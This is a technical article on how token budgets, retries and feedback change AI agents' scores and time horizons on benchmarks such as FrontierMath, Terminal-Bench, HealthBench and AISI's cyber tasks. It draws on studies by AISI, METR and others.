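| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

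Performance leveled off on HealthBench, where the average gain was small even though the budget rose by a factor of 625. Average gains on the two software benchmarks were similarly small, but the budget for Terminal-Bench rose by a factor of only 1.4. Relative to the extra tokens, models were still improving on Terminal-Bench almost as fast as on FrontierMath, although a rate calculated from such a small budget increase is rough.

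Some models also gained much more than others. McFadyen and colleagues report a spread of 10 to 11 points around the two average gains of 12 points.

They also used AISI's earlier results from two cyber tests: a set of 71 self-contained exercises, capped at 50 million tokens, and The Last Ones, capped at 100 million. Those runs used oracle feedback, five attempts per task and a partly different set of models.

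### How flat is flat?

McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as still growing if, over the last doubling of the budget, it rises at a rate of at least 1 point per tenfold increase. On Terminal-Bench, the scores of all six models were still growing at the cap, as were those of all ten models on the cyber exercises. On HealthBench, all six models' scores had levelled off within 16,000 tokens. The other benchmarks gave mixed results. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, for example, the scores of five of the six models levelled off between 64,000 and 5 million tokens.

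This test is very sensitive when there are few tasks. Twelve FrontierMath problems with five runs each give 60 runs per model under each feedback condition. If one run first succeeds between 5 and 10 million tokens, the curve rises by 1.7 points, a rate of 5.5 points per tenfold increase in tokens. A FrontierMath curve therefore counts as flat only if no run first succeeds in that range. Even with 100 tasks, two late successes in 500 runs count as growth. The verdicts on Terminal-Bench and the cyber exercises are more convincing because they are the same for every model. The FrontierMath problems were also public, so newer models may have seen some of them in training.

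A flat curve can mislead too, because some runs end long before the cap. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when a separate model judged at least three submissions in a row to be equivalent. On SWE-Bench Pro with oracle feedback, 31% of runs ended this way, only 0.3% ran out of tokens, and nearly all the others succeeded. A higher cap could therefore hardly have changed the result. In the runs stopped early, the models were no longer producing new answers, and a different scaffold might have improved their performance. On Terminal-Bench, 13% of runs with feedback hit the cap, which is consistent with its curve still rising.

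AISI's own summary of its research on larger budgets reports bigger gains than the table does, mostly because the two start from different budgets. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which gained 1.3 and 0.3 points in the table. The table starts from the most generous published limits, so it leaves out the gains models made at smaller budgets.

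Those limits are also unusual. Terminal-Bench's median time limit is only 15 minutes, near the 10 minutes that McFadyen and colleagues equate with 1 million tokens. For many tasks, AISI's starting point is therefore closer to what a model actually gets.

AISI's 25% is probably a relative increase, too. AISI gives a similar figure, about 22%, for academic questions from Humanity's Last Exam, but the six models gained only 12 percentage points there on average, even when measured from 64,000 tokens. Average success at the cap was about 66% on Terminal-Bench and 67% on SWE-Bench Pro, so a relative gain of 25% would mean a rise of about 13 points, from 53%. An evaluator who stops at 1 million tokens would miss those 13 points, while one who already allows 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro would gain little from a larger budget with this scaffold.

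### Cyber tasks up to 100 million tokens

Cyber tasks provide the strongest evidence against an early plateau. In a study published in March 2026, AISI and Irregular each tested models released in or before November 2025 on some of their private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each task had a limited number of runs, so a luckier run might have solved a few of these sooner.

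Success rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of points. If each doubling adds 5 points, raising the score by 20 points takes 16 times as many tokens. AISI says it had enough runs to show that success keeps rising, but too few to estimate the true rates precisely, and a larger sample could move the plateaus. It also couldn't measure how much of the gain came from the scaffold.

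AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two longer tasks. One was The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, and the other was a seven-step simulation of an industrial control system. Performance again rose with the logarithm of the budget, and AISI saw no plateau. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps of The Last Ones at 10 million tokens, and a 59% gain would take it to between 15 and 16. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps. On the industrial control system simulation, even the newest models averaged fewer than two steps.

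McFadyen and colleagues, who had data from some newer models, found that three of five models were still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have got stuck, while Claude Mythos Preview had completed most of the steps and probably had little left to gain.

A success rate can't keep rising in a straight line, because it can't pass 100%. *EdgeBench* (2026) tracks agents' scores over the time they spend interacting with a task's environment, and fits those scores with an S-shaped curve that levels off. The middle of such a curve is almost straight on a logarithmic scale, so AISI's results are compatible with a plateau beyond the budgets it tested.

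Budgets have kept growing since. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) reports that some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. It also notes that on Epoch AI's MirrorCode, where models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models couldn't. The work would have taken a human engineer weeks.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

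One reason why scores keep rising is that the larger budgets bring longer tasks within reach. AISI took 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, found the cheapest successful run for each, and compared its token count with the time a skilled person would need. The relationship was roughly a power law:

$$\text{tokens needed} \propto t^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0$$

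where $t$ is the human time. With an exponent of 1, a task ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens. With an exponent of 0.7 it needs about five times as many. Suppose a one-hour task takes 2 million tokens. A ten-hour task would then take between 10 and 20 million. A cap of 5 million leaves plenty of room for the first task and rules out the second, however capable the model is. The long tasks that a cap removes are also the ones that matter most for estimating a time horizon.

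The same relationship can explain why benchmark curves look so smooth. In a benchmark of ten tasks, the first might need 100,000 tokens, the second 200,000, the third 400,000 and so on. Each doubling of the budget would then let the model solve one more task and add 10 points to its score, until it solved the last task at about 51 million tokens. The overall score would rise in even steps on a logarithmic scale, even though no task would benefit from more than one doubling.

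Real tasks are less tidy, but *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) supports this account. For a given task, the number of tokens a model needs to succeed varies fairly little on a logarithmic scale, so the chance of success climbs from low to high over a narrow range of budgets and then levels off. Adding up these curves across many tasks gives a smooth, nearly straight line.

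According to Redwood Research, a model's costs at first grow in step with task size, as a person's do. Beyond some length, the model needs more and more compute for each further improvement. More capable models can handle longer tasks before they reach that point. If this is right, where a benchmark's curve flattens depends partly on which tasks its designers included. The curve for a benchmark without long tasks will flatten early, even for a model that could benefit from a hundred times the budget on harder tasks.

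AISI's estimate of the power law has some weaknesses. It includes only tasks that some agent solved, so it leaves out long tasks that needed more tokens than the cap, which could make the fitted line too shallow. AISI's exponents imply that a 40-hour task needs 13 to 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, but its rule of thumb is that an hour's work takes millions of tokens and a week's work takes billions, roughly a thousandfold increase. The estimates of how long tasks take humans are also uncertain. AISI estimated 14 hours for The Last Ones in its cyber range study and roughly 20 hours a few months later.

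Over a narrower range of task lengths, the link between human time and token use is weak. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compares the tokens that coding agents used with experts' ratings of how long each task would take. The rank correlation was only 0.32, where 1 is a perfect match in order. On about 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, agents used more tokens than on the average task rated at over an hour. This is compatible with AISI's finding, because the paper's tasks mostly differ by minutes or a few hours, while AISI's range from short exercises to long projects. But it means that human time is a poor guide to the right budget for any particular task.

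### Where more tokens didn't help

In METR's software tests, by contrast, performance largely leveled off. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, the largest budget it had used at that point. It found that the model used its tokens productively but gained only modestly beyond 5 million, and concluded that the models it had compared were unlikely to benefit from more tokens.

METR (2026) later tested Claude Opus 4.5 in the Claude Code scaffold with 8 million tokens. The curve hadn't clearly flattened, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million. The preliminary time horizon barely changed. Yet McFadyen and colleagues found that Opus 4.5, among other models, was still improving at 10 million tokens on Terminal-Bench and at 50 million on the cyber exercises. METR's choice of models therefore can't fully explain the disagreement.

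METR's shortage of very long tasks, which makes its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, may partly explain the plateau. But GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of only about 2 hours 40 minutes. METR also calculated the horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task, and got about 10 hours. That figure overestimates any real agent's horizon, because it uses the luckiest result on every task. Still, it shows that the suite contained tasks on which GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had room to improve, and extra tokens didn't help it much on those tasks.

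A more likely explanation is that the agents stopped before using their full budgets. METR suggests that prompts discouraging agents from giving up early might have improved the results moderately. McFadyen and colleagues did something similar. After every unsuccessful submission, their scaffold prompted the model to refine its answer or try a different approach. Nobody has run both set-ups on the same tasks with the same model, so it is unclear how much this difference matters.

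Some of METR's curves jump just before the token cap because METR reminds the model to submit its solution when its tokens have nearly run out. Someone who looked only at the final doubling of the budget would mistake that jump for evidence that the model needed more tokens.

Training may affect where models level off. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes models that improve with extra compute only up to the largest amount they used per task in training from models that keep improving beyond it. The second kind is more recent, and Tillman expects developers to extend it through better handling of long contexts and teams of agents. If this is right, METR's results from 2025 models are weak evidence about where later models level off.

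Sometimes progress slows without stopping. *When Agents Slow Down* measures agents with Elo ratings, which rank competitors by how often one beats another and have no maximum score. After a few context compactions, agents improved no faster than they would have by starting afresh many times and keeping the best attempt. Expert programmers in the same kind of contest improved faster than this. An agent's rating may therefore still be rising at a large budget even though continuing its earlier work helps no more than repeatedly starting afresh.

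More computation can also lower accuracy. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that accuracy didn't rise steadily with the number of tokens agents used. It cites earlier studies in which longer reasoning led models to dwell on distractions, follow spurious patterns or repeat themselves without making progress. However, the paper compares runs by the tokens they used, so its finding may only reflect that failed runs are longer.

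McFadyen and colleagues also cite research in which longer runs hurt performance. Their own curves can't show this effect because they can never fall. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered results most on HealthBench. It didn't lower them on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct solution kept it.

### Does it depend on whether work can be checked?

AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. A model can use more tokens to correct mistakes it can see, but if it can't check its answers, more attempts may only give it more answers to choose from. This fits the large gains on cyber tasks and FrontierMath and the flat curve on HealthBench, where models had no tools and couldn't test medical advice.

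But benchmarks differ in many ways besides checkability, so that pattern alone is weak evidence. The feedback conditions in McFadyen and colleagues' experiment provide a better test. If the ability to check answers explains the pattern, telling a model whether its answer is right should help most where it can't check for itself. On Humanity's Last Exam, where models had no tools, the larger budget raised scores by 15.5 points with oracle feedback and 8.3 without. On FrontierMath, where they could run calculations, the gain was almost the same with feedback (11.9 points) as without (11.4). This contrast matches the prediction, although part of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam comes from allowing repeated answers.

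HealthBench is harder to explain this way. Models that received their exact score after each answer still gained only 0.5 points between 16,000 and 10 million tokens, compared with 0.1 points without feedback. Even when the score showed that an answer was incomplete, the models couldn't produce a much better one. One possible reason is that they lacked the necessary facts. A model that has never learned that two drugs interact dangerously is unlikely to discover it by reasoning for longer, and it can't look it up without a search tool. McFadyen and colleagues also suggest that the scaffold may have been unsuitable or that the grader may have stopped rewarding improvements. The grader was certainly noisy. When two stronger models roughly agreed on a score between 0 and 1, the grader's score differed from theirs by more than 0.2 about a third of the time.

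SWE-Bench Pro also shows that performance can plateau even when models can run code. Being able to check answers may explain why extra tokens help on a task at all, while task length determines how many tokens are useful. A model that has fixed a two-hour bug and tested the fix has no use for the rest of its budget. To separate these explanations, an evaluator could give models a search tool on HealthBench, or take away the Python tool on FrontierMath, and see whether the curves change shape.

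## Does the budget change which model looks better and how fast AI improves?

A small budget can understate every model's ability and still be good enough for comparing models if they all gain about equally from extra tokens. The invented scores below show three possibilities for an older model, X, and a newer one, Y.

| As the budget grows | X at 2 million tokens | Y at 2 million tokens | X at 50 million tokens | Y at 50 million tokens |
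|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both improve equally | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| The gap widens | 30% | 40% | 45% | 75% |
| The curves cross | 40% | 30% | 50% | 70% |

If both models improve equally, an evaluator who tests only at 2 million tokens underestimates each by 20 points but ranks them correctly and gets Y's 10-point lead right. If the gap widens, the ranking is still correct, but Y's lead is 30 points at the larger budget, so anyone tracking progress from X to Y would underestimate how fast AI is improving. If the curves cross, as Petra's and Quentin's did in the exam example, the evaluator will recommend X to customers who would do better with Y.

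For agents, the evidence mostly fits a gap between newer and older models that widens as the budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually scored higher at large budgets and also started to succeed at lower token counts. Their scores then rose faster, except on HealthBench. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later models generally kept improving.

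### Time horizons at two budgets

AISI has measured how the budget affects time horizons on its self-contained cyber tasks. It recalculates each model's 80% horizon for different budget caps, counting any run that first succeeds beyond the cap as a failure.

Raising the cap twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, made horizons six or seven times as long. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the horizon for the most capable current models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

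AISI found that the larger budget lengthened newer models' horizons by a larger factor than older models', which makes measured progress faster. For models released over the past year, the fitted trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If every model's horizon had instead become seven times as long, the whole trend would have moved up but its slope would have stayed the same, because doubling times depend on ratios.

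The difference adds up quickly. At the smaller cap, AISI had estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024, which is about a sixfold increase per year. A trend 60% steeper than that would double every 2.9 months and increase about seventeenfold per year. (This is only an illustration, because the two estimates cover different periods.)

The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. When AISI published its results at the smaller cap, the longest task in the suite was 12 hours, so the figure seems to rely on extending the fitted curve beyond the data. AISI estimates the uncertainty by recalculating each horizon 1,000 times from random resamples of the tasks and runs. For Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the upper end of the resulting range was very high even at 2.5 million tokens, because the models almost never failed the longest tasks. A larger budget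 leaves even fewer failures from which to estimate their limits.

The trend is somewhat sturdier, since leaving out any one model moved the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. However, AISI made that estimate before it tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both did much better than the trend predicted. Its previous estimate, from November 2025, was 8 months. The change to 4.7 months makes the trend about 70% steeper, so a few months of new results changed AISI's estimate of the rate of progress about as much as the choice of budget does.

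### How the fitted curve affects a horizon

Both AISI and METR fit a logistic curve to success rates at different task lengths. In METR's version, the 80% horizon follows from the 50% horizon, $h$, and the slope, $\beta$:

$$h_{80\%} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when the slope is 1 and a sixteenth when the slope is 0.5, so anything that changes the slope changes the 80% horizon a great deal.

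Until March 2026, METR's calculation mistakenly included a penalty that made the curves too shallow. According to METR (2026), removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. The penalty had also generally made 80% horizons too short. AISI also uses a penalised fit, so its horizons for the strongest models may depend partly on the size of its penalty.

The logistic curve can also give odd results when a model fails a few very easy tasks. When METR counted every Claude Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve could now drop more steeply. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. Results on tasks far from a given horizon can therefore reverse two models' ranking on it.

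Sampling error is larger still. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because the models take the same tasks and their results are correlated, but METR still sees little point in caring about a lead of 10% or 20%. Comparisons between budgets should also be more precise, since AISI tests a model on the same tasks at both caps. The sevenfold change between 2 and 14 hours is probably real even if neither estimate is accurate.

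*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzes METR's data, letting tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and concludes that METR overstates 80% horizons about tenfold. METR's own alternative fits usually raised them, by up to a factor of two. Analysts apparently don't yet agree on whether the published figures are too high or too low.

The reanalysis also found that four shapes of growth, including steady exponential growth and growth that speeds up, fit METR's data equally well but give quite different forecasts. The 95% interval for the date when AI reaches a time horizon of 125 years of human work runs from June 2031 to October 2033 if growth is exponential, and from July 2028 to March 2032 under one of the accelerating shapes. The choice of budget changes the slope of the trend, but its shape remains uncertain even at a single budget.

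### New tasks or fewer tokens?

A newer model might score higher because it solves tasks that earlier models couldn't, because it succeeds more consistently, or because it needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately. They call the share of tasks a model solves in at least two independent runs its *reach*, so a single lucky success doesn't count. *Reliability* is the share of runs on those tasks that succeed, and *efficiency* is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve them.

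For each benchmark, they estimated how the three quantities changed with model generation, allowing for the difficulty of each task:

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Output tokens needed (logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +0.63 | +0.61 | −0.17 (not significant) |
| AISI's cyber exercises | +0.49 | +0.22 | −0.60 |
| Terminal-Bench | +0.25 | +0.15 | −0.17 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +0.19 | +0.22 | +0.03 (not significant) |
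| HealthBench | +0.10 | +0.01 (not significant) | −0.29 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +0.04 | +0.10 | −0.09 |

Positive numbers for reach and reliability mean that newer models did better, and negative numbers in the last column mean that they used fewer tokens. The numbers aren't average gains, because the effect also varies with difficulty, so +0.63 doesn't mean that newer models solved 63 percentage points more of the FrontierMath problems.

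With newer models, reach improved on all six benchmarks and reliability on all but HealthBench, while token use fell clearly on only four. On FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and the cyber exercises, the gains in reach and reliability were mostly on harder tasks. On the four benchmarks where token use had fallen, the effect of model generation was similar when McFadyen and colleagues used only tasks that every model could solve. Without this restriction, the efficiency comparison could be unfair to newer models, since the harder tasks they solve may need more tokens.

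These differences help explain why the gap widens. Suppose a new model can solve the same tasks as the old one with half the tokens. It will be ahead at small budgets, but the old model will catch up once both have all the tokens they need. A model with greater reach may have little advantage at small budgets, then a larger one once the budget is large enough for the harder tasks. A low cap therefore captures most of the progress in efficiency but misses much of the progress in reach.

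AISI's study of multi-step cyber attacks, which METR quotes, found both kinds of progress. Newer models improved faster at the start of a run and kept going past points where older ones got stuck.

### Do real curves cross?

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scores higher than GPT-5.4 on three coding evaluations while using fewer tokens. One of them, the internal Expert-SWE, has tasks that OpenAI estimates take people a median of 20 hours. The result fits a curve of score against tokens that has moved up and to the left, but one score per model gives little information about the rest of the curve.

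In one of METR's graphs, the ranking of models seems to change with the token budget. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) that at small token budgets, OpenAI's o1 has a longer time horizon than its successors o3 and GPT-5.

Some of that reversal may come from how METR draws the curves. It takes the results for small budgets from longer runs, so a model that submits only when its tokens have almost run out looks useless at a small budget. To confirm the reversal, METR would have to rerun all three models and tell them about the tighter limit.

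The most direct evidence comes from *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026), which compares several language models on the same benchmark items under different limits on generated tokens. The models' rankings reverse as the limit changes, so the paper treats a benchmark as having a separate ranking for each budget. Some models also do worse on an item when they can think for longer. Whether this happens depends mostly on the model and much less on the item.

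The paper also presents a router, a program that decides which model should answer each question. The token budget was more useful for that decision than the features of the question's text. A company that picks its model from a leaderboard could therefore choose badly if its token budget differs from the leaderboard's. These changes in ranking may be less common in long agent tasks, where newer models often lead at both small and large budgets.

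Results on individual tasks are less consistent than the averages. AISI notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. Chance could explain some of this. If the old model's true success rate on a task is 50% and the new model's is 70%, and an evaluator runs each five times, the new model will still score lower about 16% of the time. Some reversals are probably real, since a model's ability varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

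A reversal on one task means that a ranking can depend on which tasks the evaluator picked. It isn't necessarily a crossing, because the newer model could be worse at that task at every budget.

How a model uses its budget matters too. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* gives five cheap models extra computation and compares them, in dollars, with a single direct answer from Claude Opus 5.5. It counts the cost of both producing candidate answers and choosing between them. On the programming problems, changing how answers were chosen raised the number of correct submissions from 376 to 453 out of 500, using the same candidates, and cut costs by 12% to 49% depending on the model. The price of a run may therefore matter less than whether the set-up picks the good answers the model has already found.

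McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets across a wide range. This would reveal a point where the models' ranking reverses, if it falls within that range and each model has a reasonable chance to use its tokens well.

### Is rising spending behind METR's trend?

METR's time-horizon trend compares the best models of each year. Ord estimates that since GPT-2, these models have grown about 4,000-fold in parameters and about 100,000-fold in tokens generated per task. Efficiency has also improved, but he suspects that part of the trend reflects rising spending, which can't continue indefinitely.

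A higher cost per task isn't a problem if the tasks have grown proportionally longer. Ord therefore takes the cost of completing a task at the model's 50% time horizon and divides it by the hours a person would need, which gives an "hourly" cost.

He estimated it from a METR graph of time horizon against spending. On each model's curve he marked a "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest, and a "saturation point", where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only about 1%. The hourly cost at the sweet spot ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Costs were much higher closer to where the curves flatten. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

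Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both points. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He acknowledges that the graph covers few models and that METR apparently estimated some OpenAI models' prices from o1's, which may make those models look several times too expensive. He didn't plot hourly cost against release date, so his evidence for a trend over time is indirect.

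Dividing the budget by the horizon can also exaggerate the hourly cost. The budget is the most a model may spend on any one task, but the horizon depends on its results on all tasks, including much longer ones. Suppose a model solves two-hour tasks for $4 each and occasionally solves an eight-hour task for $40. If a lower cap would remove those long successes and pull the fitted horizon below two hours, the model seems to need a $40 budget to reach a two-hour horizon. Ord's method would then give $20 an hour, although the model solves two-hour tasks for $2 an hour.

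When Ord asked METR for its cost data, METR warned him that its total spending is sometimes many times what the result required, because it runs models until their performance levels off and doesn't try to economise.

METR's researchers have been less worried about cost. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview recorded three months before Ord's essay, METR's David Rein said recent models had a limit of about 8 million tokens. He thought this was at least ten times cheaper than paying a skilled person to do the longer tasks. But he expected very long tasks to become expensive, and said it would then be important to measure success and cost together. METR's later work on the expenditure horizon measures them together for a single contest.

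Rein's estimate is hard to reconcile with $350 an hour for o3. Approximate prices and dividing a cap by a horizon could explain much of the difference. Kwa and colleagues found that most successful runs cost less than a tenth of what human labor would, which also supports Rein's estimate, though successful runs are probably cheaper than failed ones.

AISI's results help separate progress from spending, at least for cyber tasks. Horizons doubled every 4.7 months with the cap fixed at 2.5 million tokens, so larger caps can't explain that growth, though newer models may have used more of their allowance or cost more per token. McFadyen and colleagues' efficiency results also suggest that spending doesn't explain everything, because newer models often needed fewer output tokens for tasks that earlier ones could already solve. But the trend is steeper at 50 million tokens, so some recent progress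 is visible only to people who can pay for the larger budget.

For METR's software tasks, the most informative comparison would cap every model's spending at the same fraction of what a person would cost. If time horizons grow just as fast under that cap, higher spending relative to human labor isn't driving the trend. If they grow more slowly, the difference shows how much of the trend depends on that spending.

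Epoch AI raises a different objection to Ord's pessimism. It accepts that using a new model can be expensive at first, but argues that the expense is temporary because the price of reaching any fixed level of capability falls quickly. Ord also expects prices to fall after a model first reaches a given horizon, but unlike Epoch AI, he thinks practical use will lag further and further behind METR's trend. That would require the starting price of each new horizon to rise faster than falling prices can offset.

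## Should retries and feedback count as the model's own ability?

An evaluator can use much of a large compute budget on retries, either by running the model many times or by letting it submit many answers in one run. If one success counts as solving the task, the score can rise a lot even though the model is no better at any single attempt. How much the higher score reflects the model's ability depends largely on who or what picks out the right answer.

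### How retries raise the chance of success

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened on the others. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and $k$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 500.

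Scores on whole benchmarks rise more slowly, because some tasks are much harder than others. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three programming tasks that OpenAI's early Codex model solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt, an average of 36%. If every task had that 36% chance, the score after ten attempts would be 99%. The true figure is 63%, because the chance of solving the hardest task is still only 5%. Even after 100 attempts, the average would be about 80%.

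*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that applying the pass@k formula to a benchmark's average success rate gives an upper limit on pass@k, which is exact only if every task has the same success rate. Tasks that the model can never solve also limit pass@k, to 90% if they make up a tenth of the benchmark.

Tasks with very low success rates also change the shape of the curve. On a single task with a 1% success rate, every 69 attempts halve the chance that the model has yet to succeed. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the average over many tasks can improve far more slowly. If enough tasks have success rates near zero, the share still unsolved after $k$ attempts falls roughly as $k^{-b}$, where $b$ depends on how many such tasks there are. With $b=0.5$, halving the unsolved share takes four times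 as many attempts.

In practice the evaluator doesn't know $p$. Putting the observed success rate into the formula gives a biased estimate, which is too low on average. Chen and colleagues instead generate $n$ attempts per task, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain no correct attempt. If one of ten attempts is correct and $k$ is 5, half of the groups contain the correct attempt, so the estimate is 50%. The biased method would give 41%. Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts per task to estimate pass@k for $k$ up to 100.

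They also found that the best temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is) depends on $k$. For one model, a low temperature was best for a single attempt and a much higher one was best for 100, because varied attempts are more likely to include a success. An evaluator who tunes a model for pass@100 may therefore make it worse for someone who asks only once.

### Finding an answer and recognising it

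Pass@k is the score a model would get if an oracle picked the best of its $k$ attempts. Without the oracle, much of the gain from extra attempts can disappear. A version of Codex solved 37.7% of Chen and colleagues' problems with one attempt and 77.5% when the researchers used the tests to pick from 100 attempts. When they instead picked the attempt the model had given the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%.

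Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) made this gap widely known in *Large Language Monkeys*. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, using up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On a set of maths problems, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. They then tried to pick the right answers by majority vote and with a reward model, a model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the most that any of these methods raised the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

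Bay and Yearick have since explained why voting stops improving accuracy. More votes only make the model's most common answer more certain to win. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Ten attempts will include the right answer with probability 97%, but a vote over a thousand attempts will almost certainly return the wrong one, which is worse than answering once and being right 30% of the time. They find that the result of a vote usually settles within a few dozen attempts.

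Better ways of choosing among a model's answers have narrowed the gap. *FineVerify* (2026) has a model check each candidate answer in detail. A model can be much better at recognising a right answer than at finding one. On one set of web-search questions, GPT-5-mini was right on 45.0% of single attempts, but when its attempts included a right answer, this method picked one 80.3% of the time.

In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) ask a model to score whole agent runs. They average over all the scores it might have given instead of taking the most likely one. With this verifier they reached 86.5% on Terminal-Bench. An oracle choosing among the runs of every system on the leaderboard would reach 98.9%, but no single model produced all those runs. Given a successful run and a failed one, the verifier picked the successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

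Automatic checkers make mistakes too. Suppose an agent keeps writing programs until one passes the tests. Each program is correct with probability $p$, and wrong but good enough to pass with probability $q$. The first program to pass is then correct with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+q}$$

With $p$ at 10% and $q$ at 5%, this is 67%, however many attempts the agent is allowed. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that weaker models were more prone to such false passes on two programming benchmarks. They conclude that no number of retries would let a weak model match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

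A model can also reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the small model's correct solutions to grade-school maths problems and judged over 90% of them to be soundly reasoned, even on problems it rarely solved. However, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) finds that correct answers with faulty reasoning persist as the number of attempts grows and are more common on harder benchmarks. *AgentLens* (2026) studies 122 "lucky passes", in which coding agents passed the tests despite flaws in how they had worked. In 94.3% of them, the agent failed to verify its work.

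### What resubmission and feedback add

Retries within a single run differ from independent attempts because the model can see its earlier answers. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much their models gained between the first submission and the end of the run. As in their capability curves, they counted a run as successful if it included at least one correct submission, which on HealthBench meant one that scored above 0.38.

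| Benchmark | Average gain (points) | Without feedback | With oracle feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.3 | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 14.4 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 14.2 | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 10.4 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 6.4 | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. The models couldn't check their own answers on Humanity's Last Exam, and they kept finding new correct ones for about a dozen submissions. On FrontierMath and HealthBench, they made 90% of their gains within three submissions.

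The gains without feedback also rely on an oracle, though less obviously. The model isn't told which of its submissions is correct, but the scorer gives credit if any of them is. A student who handed in twelve answers to one question would not normally get full marks just because one of them was right. The results for first and last submissions showed that scores on most of these benchmarks are lower when only one answer counts. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues found that a language model choosing among the submissions could recover much of the difference on some benchmarks. The score for the chosen submission would be a fairer measure of what the model can do without outside help.

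### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one run using the whole token budget with ten independent runs that each used a tenth of it. The ten runs counted as a success if any of them solved the task.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
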